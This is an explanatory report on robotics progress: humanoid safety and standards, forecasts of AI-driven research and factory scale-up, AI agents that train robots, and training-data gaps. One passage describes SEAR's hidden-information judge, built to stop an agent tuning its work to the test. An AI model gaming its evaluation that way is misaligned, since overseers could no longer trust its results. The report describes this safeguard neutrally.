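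The list of partners therefore can't settle the argument. It would help to know whether the tenth company to automate packing needs much less data and engineering than the first, and whether progress on laundry makes packing easier. For now, the evidence from paid work favours Goldberg's view. According to Epoch AI, robots are used commercially for the simpler tasks, for which purpose-built systems already work well.

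If robots spread one task at a time, the economic effect could be modest. Epoch AI describes the view that factories have already divided their work into narrow jobs for machines and thinking jobs for people, leaving few jobs where a lack of dexterity holds robots back. The counterargument is that cheaper, more adaptable robots could reach smaller firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. A general model would matter most to these firms, because it could lower the cost of setting up each new task.

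### Why walking robots work behind barriers

The emergency button on a fixed industrial arm stops it by cutting its power. Cutting a walking robot's power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button, because the robot needs power to stay upright.

Brooks explains that such a fall is so dangerous because of how humanoids keep their balance. People walk with springy legs that store energy in their tendons and reuse it on the next step. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, their powerful motors pump in energy to keep them upright. If the robot recovers, its feet push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, that energy goes into its freely swinging metal legs, which hit anyone in the way at high speed.

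The danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass, so Brooks calculates that it needs eight times as much energy to make the same movements. At one and a half times the size, it needs about 3.4 times as much. People who feel safe next to a half-size humanoid therefore can't assume that a full-size one is safe too.

The energy of the fall itself grows even faster, because a taller robot also falls further. Doubling a robot's size multiplies this energy by about 16. For an 80-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 90 centimetres, the energy is roughly 700 joules, about the same as for a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from ten metres. Staying three metres away, as Brooks advises, keeps people out of reach of a robot that falls flat.

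Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal, in a report also published by Mint, that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids, although one had kicked a small child during a performance in China. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate keeps its robots from falling over by putting them on wheels, with the battery low in the base.

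Keeping robots and workers apart with barriers is the simplest answer, but it weakens the case for a human shape. Brooks asks why anyone would build a humanoid for a space without people when a special-purpose machine could do the job. A commenter on his essay, who appeared to work for Agility, replied that the industry normally separates robots from workers. The commenter expected a robot that could safely leave its cage within about two years. Vulcan, too, works in an area that people don't enter. But inside a cage a humanoid competes with machines designed for the task, and in warehouses those machines are well ahead.

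### The safety standard for balancing robots

Until recently, no international safety standard covered industrial robots that have to balance. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

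ISO, the international standards organisation, is working on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a draft under committee review. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and a second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots.

Work on the standard began in May 2025 and now involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. They aim to publish it around May 2028. Standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators can refuse robots that don't meet them. GXO hopes to start using Apollo in late 2027, so Apptronik may have to show that its robots are safe around workers before the standard exists.

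China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half a normal walking pace. A lower speed makes collisions gentler but does little to soften a fall. Under the standards, a robot should also succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects and 85% of grasps of soft or fragile ones. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, calls these figures a minimum. Both are far below what a warehouse needs, since even before the latest improvement Amazon's test robots missed only about one parcel in 45.

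ISO's draft doesn't apply to home robots such as NEO, for which it refers readers to the service-robot standard. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control.

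## The view that AI doing research will speed up robotics

The first three views of the future of robotics are mostly based on what human researchers and engineers can do. People who hold the fourth view expect AI systems to take over much of that research and engineering. If they are right, the field's past pace is a poor guide to its future pace.

The best-known version of this view is AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the reasoning behind its robots in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast:

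1. AI companies automate their own research first, because that lets them go faster.
2. The faster research produces superintelligence, which means AI that is better than the best people at everything and learns from as little data as they do.
3. Superintelligent systems need machines to act in the physical world, so they work on robotics. With a million of them driving progress, robots improve much faster than they have so far.
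4. The companies convert car factories to make robots, and AI directs the human workers. The robots then help to build more factories, which make more and better robots.

Kokotajlo defends the third step briefly. He argues that the laws of physics must allow machines to do manual work, since people can do it, and that robots have made decent progress in the past five to ten years. He thinks superintelligence would learn to control robots very quickly "by definition", because it would need no more data than a person, and he expects mass production to be the bigger obstacle. But this definition assumes that better research can remove the need for large amounts of physical data, which proponents of the other views dispute.

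Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes less in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He supposes only that AI becomes able to do people's mental work at a competitive cost, and concludes that robots would multiply quickly even without superintelligence or new technology. His argument mainly concerns the fourth step, while the AI Futures Project's depends on all the steps.

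### AI agents that train robots

A company can run thousands of software experiments at once, but a robot arm takes just as long to insert a plug whether a person or an AI wrote its program. Somebody also has to put the parts back after each attempt and judge whether it worked. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to automate both tasks in *ENPIRE*. The team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, included Goldberg.

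Each of their eight workstations had a two-armed robot, its own computing hardware and its own coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. In the first stage, the agents built the test set-up with feedback from people. The agents wrote limits on the robot's movements, a routine that put the objects back, and a program that judged success. For the last of these, they had a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. When the task was putting pins into holes, the program checked the alignment in the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force.

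People then withdrew, and the agents read research papers, changed the policy's training code, ran the new policy on the robot, studied the logs and videos, and tried again. They also shared code, so one agent could copy a change that had worked for another.

The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, filling a box with pins and cutting a zip tie, but the robot was allowed eight retries in each run. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on about 40% of them would also reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that a robot at work has to recover from its mistakes.

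All three agents that the team tested on the block task solved it in simulation, two of them reaching 95% in about two hours, but two of the three failed on the real robot. The agents wrote explicit rules for this task instead of training a neural network. Xiao and colleagues blame the failures on friction and robot movements that vary from trial to trial.

Supporters of this view often answer that many robots can practise at once. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, so the work went only about two and a half times as fast. Agents in larger teams spent more time reading one another's work and less time running their robots, and the amount of text they processed grew faster than the number of robots.

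Another answer is to run most of the trials in simulation. *SimEX* (2026), from Amazon, describes agents that do this and run only a few trials on the real robot. They use each real trial to correct the simulator, which then helps them work out why an attempt failed and screen possible fixes. The robots learned to fold towels, scan barcodes and handle plates without human demonstrations, using ten minutes of real-robot time. Tight fits would be a harder test, though, because a towel tolerates errors that would jam a plug.

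Agents can also take over parts of the training. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes ReCoVLA, a system that responds to a robot's failures. A vision-language model describes what went wrong, and other software matches the description to ready-made parts of a reward function, the formula that scores a robot during reinforcement learning. The robot then learns a small correction for that failure, while the main model stays unchanged.

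Writing a good reward function is hard. In *Hyperagents* (2026), AI agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot that had to raise its body as high as possible. One approach taught the robot only to stand as tall as it could, although jumping would have taken it higher.

*SEAR* (2026) comes closest to giving an agent a robotics researcher's whole job. In one of its three modes, the agent collects recordings from robots running hand-written programs, selects the useful ones, fine-tunes Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on them, tests the result and decides what to try next. The study covers seven AI models, 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. A separate judge grades the final policy using information the agent can't see, which makes it harder for the agent to tune its work to the test.

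In these experiments, people chose the tasks, and the agents mostly combined and adjusted known methods such as imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The results support the claim that AI can do much of the engineering behind a single skill, but Kokotajlo's third step also needs agents to find methods that work across many skills. *ENPIRE* gives one early sign of this. The team added the agents' notes on what they learned from the pin task to the instructions for fitting graphics cards into a motherboard, and the agents reached a high success rate there too.

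### How fast factories could make robots

If this research did produce a robot that could do most manual work, manufacturers would then have to make it in large numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly they could do so. By its estimate, companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Production of robot arms, at about 570,000, was doubling only every eight years. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from almost nothing and because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

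They first looked at what happened when war suddenly raised demand for complex goods. The table gives the number by which output multiplied each year, before and after the shock:

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
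| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then imagine a similar shock for robots at the end of 2027, when they expect production of about 200,000 humanoids a year, doubling every nine months. That is a yearly multiplier of about 2.5, which the shock would raise to between 3.5 and 5.5. Over three years, output would grow 43-fold to 166-fold, which fits their range of roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

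Denain and Rivière get lower numbers when they count factories and parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and they think six to nine months is realistic for a new plant in China if money is not a constraint. In the West a new factory usually takes two years or more, but a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

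Most parts would not limit humanoid production. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Each year the world makes about 3 million of one type, the planetary gearbox. At six per humanoid, that would supply only 500,000 robots, even if no other industry bought any.

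Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could lead suppliers to raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. But better hands would use up some of the gain. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more. The better hands Brooks calls for would therefore make it harder to increase the number of robots quickly, unless robots can do most useful work with simple grippers.

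Denain and Rivière judge that, three years after the shock, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Much of the first year would be spent building capacity. They assume that ordinary people run everything, and mostly leave out robots that help to build robots, so their estimates give only a baseline for judging the view's third and fourth steps.

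### From 25,000 humanoids in half a year

The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier, according to City News Service. IDC put the market at $740 million, or about $30,000 a robot.

A rise of 432% means that shipments multiplied by 5.3 in a year. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every five months. Shipments of 25,000 in six months are equivalent to 50,000 a year, so reaching 10 million a year would take a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. Counting from April 2026, the middle of the half-year, the date depends heavily on how long each doubling takes:

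- At five months per doubling, shipments would reach that rate in mid-2029.
- At nine months, they would reach it at the end of 2031.
- At twelve months, they would reach it in late 2033.

At the fastest of these rates, humanoids would use up the world's present supply of planetary gearboxes by autumn 2027, so the trend can continue only if suppliers expand soon. Makers also need buyers who want the robots for work. Shanghai, where many of the leading companies operate, aims to have 8,000 humanoids on factory production lines by 2028, less than a third of the number shipped worldwide in six months.

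Companies' own plans are more ambitious. In July 2026 AgiBot expected total shipments of 40,000 to 50,000 units that year, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It delivered its 20,000th robot on 24 September, so to reach even the lower figure it would have to ship at least as many robots in the last 14 weeks of the year as it had in its whole history. AgiBot also said that its first factory workstation took four months to set up and that later copies took one to two weeks. If other customers see the same improvement, installing robots may limit growth less than making them.

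UBTECH opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that it covers about 14,000 square metres and should make more than 10,000 robots a year, one every ten minutes. These figures roughly match Denain and Rivière's assumption of about one humanoid a year per square metre. So far, UBTECH has confirmed the ten-minute pace mainly in simulation.

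### Converted car plants and coached workers

AI 2027 describes a much faster build-up than any of these figures implies. In the scenario, the United States and China create special economic zones where AI plans the work and governments waive most regulations. Within about a year, factories in the zones make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière think humanoid production could reach that rate after about three years, but only if much goes right. However, AI 2027 counts robots of all kinds, including factory robots, self-driving vehicles and mining machines, not only humanoids.

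Kokotajlo started from wartime production and multiplied its speed by about five, which he calls a guess. He reasons that the best industrial managers are much faster than average ones, so human managers must be far from any hard limit. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he argues, superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Applied to Tesla's Shanghai plant, this would mean building a car factory in about four months. Better planning might achieve that, but it wouldn't make concrete set faster, and we can't infer much from the gap between good and average managers about how much of the remaining time is spent on such waiting.

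He also points to Ukraine, where he thinks drone production rose from hundreds a year to several million. Denain and Rivière's growth figure for small piloted drones is much lower, because it covers the whole world and starts from a large base. Wartime growth is fastest for products that hardly existed before. Humanoids fit that description today, but they won't once factories are making millions of them.

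When the interviewer raised regulation and lobbying, Kokotajlo replied that the wartime examples already include such delays, and that critics should name a specific bottleneck that even superintelligence couldn't overcome. The best candidate Denain and Rivière found is reducers. But they point out that making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that making computer chips does, so a shortage would probably delay the build-up without stopping it.

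The AI Futures Project imagines finding enough workers by having AI coach unskilled people through a phone or smart glasses, telling them where each part goes. Most of the jobs in Denain and Rivière's robot factories don't need advanced skills, but specialists are harder to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI testing organisation METR and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI, Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks stayed, restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, since automating chip production would be very profitable, and she thinks more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

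### Factories that reproduce themselves

Binder's calculation applies once robots can do all the work in industry. Today, building a second factory is pointless if nobody is available to work in it. When factories can make their own robot workers, the owners can reinvest most of the output.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of reinvestment. Suppose machines and buildings worth $100 million produce $80 million of goods a year after paying for materials, and $10 million of that replaces whatever wears out. If people consume the other $70 million, the economy stays the same size. If the owners continuously reinvest it in more machines and buildings, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year.

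Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all US industries could expand together. He uses government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and computer chips make up so little of the total that raising their cost tenfold would hardly change the result.

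The build-up would start slowly, because few automated factories exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, and robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that has also written about an "industrial explosion", he argues that competition would make it hard for any country to choose slow growth. AI 2027 also starts from a doubling time of about a year, but suggests it could fall to weeks or even hours, citing plants and insects that multiply within weeks and bacteria that multiply within hours. Those examples show that fast reproduction is possible, but not that an economy which has to make steel, motors and chips could achieve it.

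The weakest assumption is that robots can do all of the work. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. In the debate with Cotra, Lee objects that the remaining tasks are spread across the world, from a mine in Chile to the crawl space under a house, and each needs somebody on the spot. He expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest and repair the machines. He is also wary of extrapolating from working prototypes. Six years ago he thought Starship's delivery robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

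Robots do some of the work of building robots at UBTECH's factory. The company's wheeled robots unload pallets, refill bins and carry parts between workstations, while other machines drive the screws. This is mostly logistics work that robots already do in warehouses. To reproduce themselves, robots would also have to make the reducers, motors and chips, and repair the machines that make those parts.

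Cotra wants researchers to map AI's whole supply chain, including mines, power plants and chip factories, and track how many people it still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

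## Whether enough training data can be collected

The four views disagree most plainly about data, and Goldberg has put a number on the shortage.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg builds on an idea from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, who measured robot data and language data in the same unit, hours of human time. In A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), an interview published by a robotics trade association, Goldberg goes through the arithmetic:

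1. Physical Intelligence had recorded about 10,000 hours of teleoperation. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is roughly one year of continuous recording.
2. A person would need about 1.2 billion hours to read the data used to train one of the largest vision-language models. At 10,000 hours to the year, that is 120,000 years.
3. Robots therefore have about one year of data, while language models have more than 100,000.

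Goldberg concludes in an editorial that, at the current rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for robots as ChatGPT had. The figure is only a rough order of magnitude. He gets the same answer whether he counts text and images, as in the editorial, or text alone, as in The Robot Report.

The comparison makes four assumptions:

- **An hour of reading is worth an hour of robot data.** There is no established exchange rate. An hour of robot data includes video and thousands of joint positions, but much of it may show the same towel.
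- **Robots need as much data as language models.** Goldberg thinks they need more, because choosing positions and rotations for many joints is harder than choosing the next word. But developers trained language models on all the text they could get, which may be more than the minimum. Robot models also start with knowledge from the web.
- **Collection stays at about one year of data per year.** This is the weakest assumption, because companies can buy more robots.
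- **Only recordings of robots count.** If video of people also counts, the gap shrinks a great deal.

### What a fleet of robots could record

As Goldberg points out, eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. If each robot records for eight hours a day on 250 days, it produces 2,000 hours a year. A fleet would reach 1.2 billion hours in the following times:

| Robots | Hours recorded per year | Years needed |
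|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 600 |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 60 |
| 100,000 | 200 million | 6 |

Three shifts of operators would cut these times by two thirds. At $20 an hour, the operators' wages would total $24 billion, whatever the size of the fleet. That is a lot of money, but the largest technology companies could pay it if they were confident of the result.

Real fleets have recorded far less. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of public datasets. AgiBot World contains 2,976 hours from 100 robots, or about 30 hours per robot. For DROID, 50 people spent 12 months collecting 350 hours, or seven hours each. They recorded in 564 different scenes, which makes the data more useful, but much of their time probably went on moving and setting up the robots.

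Robot training datasets are growing, though. *π0* used about 10,000 hours of data in 2024, and a later Physical Intelligence model used "tens of thousands of hours", according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). If the largest dataset doubled every year from 10,000 hours, it would reach 1.2 billion hours after about 17 years.

Video of people could do more to close the gap. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, a third of the gap, although only some of it shows people handling objects. If 600,000 workers also wore head cameras for a full working year, they would record 1.2 billion hours. Teleoperation would take as many hours of labour, but these workers are already doing paid work, and nobody needs to buy a robot.

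### Teleoperation and hand-held grippers

Teleoperation records the images from a robot's cameras and the exact movements that followed, which are what a robot model has to learn. It requires a robot, controls, a prepared scene, maintenance and a trained operator for the whole session. Ma, Bi and colleagues put the cost of ALOHA, a cheap two-armed design, at about $20,000 per station.

Robot training data mainly lacks variety. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes about 14,600 hours of robot data covering several types of robot. Of the 751 labels for the real-robot tasks, 130 include the word "place", 31 "fold" and only 20 "insert". A very large dataset can therefore still contain little assembly work.

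More teleoperation data helps. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, the developers of the LingBot-VLA model reported steady gains as they increased its robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

People can record training data without a robot by doing tasks in ordinary homes or workshops with a hand-held gripper that is like the robot's and has a camera attached. *PRIME W0* (2026) used about 3,000 hours of such recordings, alongside 6,000 hours of teleoperation and 1,000 of simulation. The hand-held recordings covered more places but had no fixed camera showing the whole scene, so the developers hid that view at random during training to teach the model to work with or without it. A person's arm can also move in ways the robot's arm can't, so the robot may be unable to copy some of the recorded movements.

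### First-person video of people

To turn video into training data, software has to estimate how the camera moved and where the wrist and fingers were in each frame. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The estimates contain errors, especially when an object hides the fingers, and ordinary video doesn't record force.

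Developers also discard most of the video. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept about 1,850 of about 18,000 hours of raw video after cutting it into complete actions and removing clips with poor images or tracking. The number of hours a company reports may therefore be a poor measure of how much its model can learn from.

Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property owner Brookfield, which has more than 100,000 homes. People record first-person video of their ordinary activities in these homes. Figure claims that after training on this video alone, its robot could walk through cluttered rooms in response to commands such as "go to the fridge". This is progress towards working in unfamiliar rooms, but the model only had to choose the robot's speed and direction. Figure does not claim that the robot learned to handle objects this way, and it does not report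 a success rate or the hours of video used.

Nature Will (2026), a start-up in San Francisco, announced a model called Natura-1 in October. The company says the model has 50 billion parameters, was trained on more than a million hours of first-person human data, and can control robot hands and follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. The announcement includes no success rates.

The largest collections of human data are now much larger than the largest teleoperated ones:

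| Dataset or model | Hours | How the data was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperation in 564 scenes |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Teleoperation with 100 robots |
| π0 | more than 10,000 | Teleoperation with seven types of robot |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | Head cameras and headsets |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Head-mounted cameras on 14,228 factory workers |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Web video, more than 800,000 hours of it first-person |
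| Natura-1 | more than 1,000,000 | First-person human data, by Nature Will's account |

### How much robot data video can replace

Zheng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that more video improves fine manipulation. They trained versions of one model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, then fine-tuned each on the same robot recordings, up to 100 per task. The five tasks included separating a card from a deck, using tongs and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for finishing part of a task, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and was still rising at 20,000 hours.

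The model's error in predicting human hand movements followed

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

Zheng and colleagues define *D* as the number of hours, but then the error would be negative at 20,000 hours, so *D* must be in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and would reach zero at about 3 million. The curve has to flatten before then, because people do the same thing in slightly different ways and the error cannot reach zero. Since the constants are rounded, the 3 million figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 18 million hours, but even 18 million is under 2% of Goldberg's 1.2 billion. Long before they close his gap, companies could therefore find out whether video is enough.

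Ma, Bi and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then fine-tuned both on the same 1,500 recordings from AgiBot's robots. On tasks not included in the fine-tuning, the model trained on human video had about 20% lower prediction error. More robot data didn't reduce the error on these tasks.

The comparison favours video in one respect, because people work faster than teleoperated robots. In 100 hours, the human video contained about 45,000 recorded movement sequences and the robot data about 8,000. The comparison also measures only prediction error. In tests on a real robot, the video-trained model succeeded in 90% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, while a model without video pretraining succeeded in none. The researchers did not include the model trained on robot data in these tests, so the results don't show whether video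 beats robot data in practice.

Other researchers asked how many robot recordings a task still needs once a model has learned from people:

- Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ego4WAM*, had a robot fold cloth. When they cut its robot recordings from 300 to 100, it did much worse, but adding 500 recordings of people folding cloth brought success back to 80%. With only 20 robot recordings, the same human recordings were not enough. The robot reached 80% again after the model had also trained on a broad mixture of human video and about 90 hours of robot data from other tasks.
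- In *WAM-TTT* (2026), average success on three tasks was 59.5% with 100 robot recordings per task and 74.1% with 100 human recordings added. With 10 robot and 190 human recordings it was 51.4%, worse than with robot data alone.
- *HumanEgo* (2026) found the opposite with 30 minutes of data in total. Success was 65% with robot data alone and 95% with human data alone, and replacing some of the human data with teleoperation lowered it. The paper credits smoother human movements and a way of representing actions that is the same for a person and a robot.

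The three studies used different tasks and models, so *HumanEgo* doesn't refute the others. The safest conclusion is that human video can cut the robot data needed for a new task by a large factor, but usually not to zero. Zheng and colleagues got furthest by adding a stage of matched human and robot recordings, with only four hours of robot data. Their robot then folded shirts successfully 88% of the time after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Without either the large video collection or the matched recordings, it failed.

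Nobody has established how much money human video saves compared with robot data. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) finds human video more cost-effective if robot data costs 4 to 16 times as much per hour, but it assumes that ratio rather than measuring it.

Results from Yuan and colleagues cast doubt on whether human video can teach robots the finest movements, such as those needed to use a screwdriver or insert a plug. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of their 1,850 hours. On recordings of a real robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent fall. Each of the two models they tested succeeded about six percentage points more often on simulated kitchen tasks, a gain of 13 to 14 successes in 240 attempts that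 could be chance. Yuan and colleagues suspect that differences between human and robot hands, and mistakes in the estimated finger positions, limit what carries over.

### Simulation and the sim-to-real gap

A simulated robot can practise thousands of times at once, and the software can reset the scene instantly and record the exact position of every object and the forces acting on it. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot.

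Developers reduce the gap between simulation and reality with domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's settings, such as weight, friction, lighting and camera position, from one attempt to the next. A policy that works across all these variations is more likely to work in reality, even though none of the simulated worlds matches it exactly.

Suppose a robot has to lift a cup that weighs 3 newtons, or about 300 grams, between two fingers. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

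*F* = 3 / (2μ)

where μ measures the friction between finger and cup. If the simulator sets μ to 0.6, a squeeze of 2.5 newtons is enough, and the policy may learn to use 3. If the real value is 0.4, the cup needs 3.75 newtons, so the robot drops it. When the simulator varies μ between 0.3 and 0.9, the policy learns to squeeze with at least 5 newtons and holds the real cup. But it may now crush a paper cup that a gentler grip would have held. A robot that can feel slipping could avoid this by starting gently and squeezing harder when needed, so randomization works better when the robot's sensors can detect what varies.

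Goldberg says simulation works well for flying and walking robots but not for manipulation. A walking robot mostly touches the ground, which is usually hard. If its foot lands a centimetre from where the simulator predicted, the robot can correct for it at the next step. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, the gap between them is a few hundredths of a millimetre, so a simulator's small errors about where the edges touch can be larger than the gap. Friction also depends on microscopic features of the surfaces, which engineers can't easily measure. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

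Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. The position and angle of a rigid box take six numbers to describe, but a towel or a cable can bend at every point. The simulator has to calculate how all these points move, which depends on the material's stiffness and how it rubs against itself. Randomizing the settings helps only if the simulator can reproduce the right kind of behaviour.

Simulation can still help robots learn manipulation despite the gap. The towel folding in *SimEX* and Intrinsic's cable contest both relied on training in simulation. *SimEX* suggests that a small amount of real data can correct a simulator, at least for one task at a time. *PRIME W0* also uses simulation in a supporting role, for long tasks and difficult contacts that are expensive to record.

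### Generated video and robots at work

Video-generating models could in principle supply unlimited footage of tasks that nobody has filmed. But this footage contains no measured forces, and the models can get the physics wrong, as happened in NVIDIA's toaster test.

Editing real video is a more cautious approach. *HuRo* (2026) describes software that replaces the people in about 1,317 hours of first-person video with a two-armed robot. The edited video keeps the real task and object movements but looks more like what the robot will see.

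Robots that do paid work record data from real contact, and customers cover the cost. Ambi has 22 years of parcel-sorting data, or about 190,000 hours, which is many times what Physical Intelligence had used for *π0*. Ambi is Goldberg's own company, and its data had already passed his estimate of the largest dataset, though that estimate counted only teleoperation. But Ambi's data covers a single task, and according to Goldberg, companies save little of what their other industrial robots record.

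Robots can also record their own practice. *Mulligan* (2026) compares several systems that learn single tasks this way. One learned to unscrew something from 31 demonstrations, recorded in half an hour, and 755 attempts over about eight hours. *Mulligan*'s own robot needed about four hours to learn to route a cable. These are small amounts of data, but somebody has to supply them for every new task. At eight hours each, 10,000 tasks would take one robot 80,000 hours, or 100 robots about five months of eight-hour working days.

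### What would show that data is the limit

If the amount of data is the limit, robots should keep improving as developers add hours and change nothing else. Zheng and colleagues found such improvement up to 20,000 hours. Their result would be more convincing if extra data also improved the last few millimetres of an insertion, and if the finger errors that Yuan and colleagues found began to fall with ten or a hundred times more video. If those errors do not fall while the robot gets better at reaching, better hand tracking or touch data would help more than extra hours.

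Some results suggest that the choice of data matters more than the amount. With 4,000 hours of human data covering 500 common tasks, Sun and colleagues' model did as well on long simulated tasks as it did with 12,000 hours covering 6,000 tasks. It did slightly better on tests of generalisation with the smaller dataset. Adding rarer tasks also made it worse at precise work.

Developers may also be using existing data badly. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, gave a VLA instructions such as "move upward", together with a camera image. It moved in the right direction in 98% of 100 cases when the image matched the instruction, but in only 35% when the image came from a recording of the opposite movement, so it was relying on the image more than the words. They then cut existing recordings into short movements, described each in words and trained a model on the movements and descriptions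 without images. This gave better results than ordinary training on robot recordings. Combining the two kinds of training raised success on real tasks from 38% without pretraining to 83%, without any new recordings.

Qu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RoboHarness*, used no robot training. They gave a general language model tools for marking points in an image, and conventional planning software turned its choices into arm movements. On ten simulated household tasks, the system scored higher on average than the trained robot models they compared it with. They ran each task only five times and wrote a separate prompt for each one. The result suggests that robots may need less data for deciding what to do and where to reach, but it doesn't cover the forces and slipping involved in fitting tight parts.

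Natura-1 could provide a harder test because, if Nature Will's figure is right, it has about 50 times as much human data as *EgoScale*. An independent laboratory could give the model a key and lock it has never handled and count how many robot recordings it needs to succeed reliably. If it needs about as many as smaller models do, more hours of the same kind of video probably won't make up for the shortage of robot data.

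## Whether skills carry over to new objects, rooms and robots

Robots need less training data when their skills carry over to new settings. If a robot that has learned to clear a table in one kitchen can do it in any kitchen, developers need far fewer recordings than if it has to learn each kitchen separately. Physical Intelligence and Figure have both tested robots in unfamiliar rooms, but their tests measure different things.

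### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a two-armed robot has learned to load a dishwasher from recordings made in several kitchens. It can then meet four kinds of novelty:

- **New objects:** the dishes include a thin-stemmed glass and a heavy pan, and the robot has handled neither.
- **New rooms:** the dishwasher is on the other side of the sink, its door has a different handle, and a table blocks the usual approach.
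- **New tasks:** the owner asks the robot to unload the machine or clean its filter, which no recording shows.
- **New robot bodies:** the developer runs the same policy on a robot with one long arm instead of two short ones.

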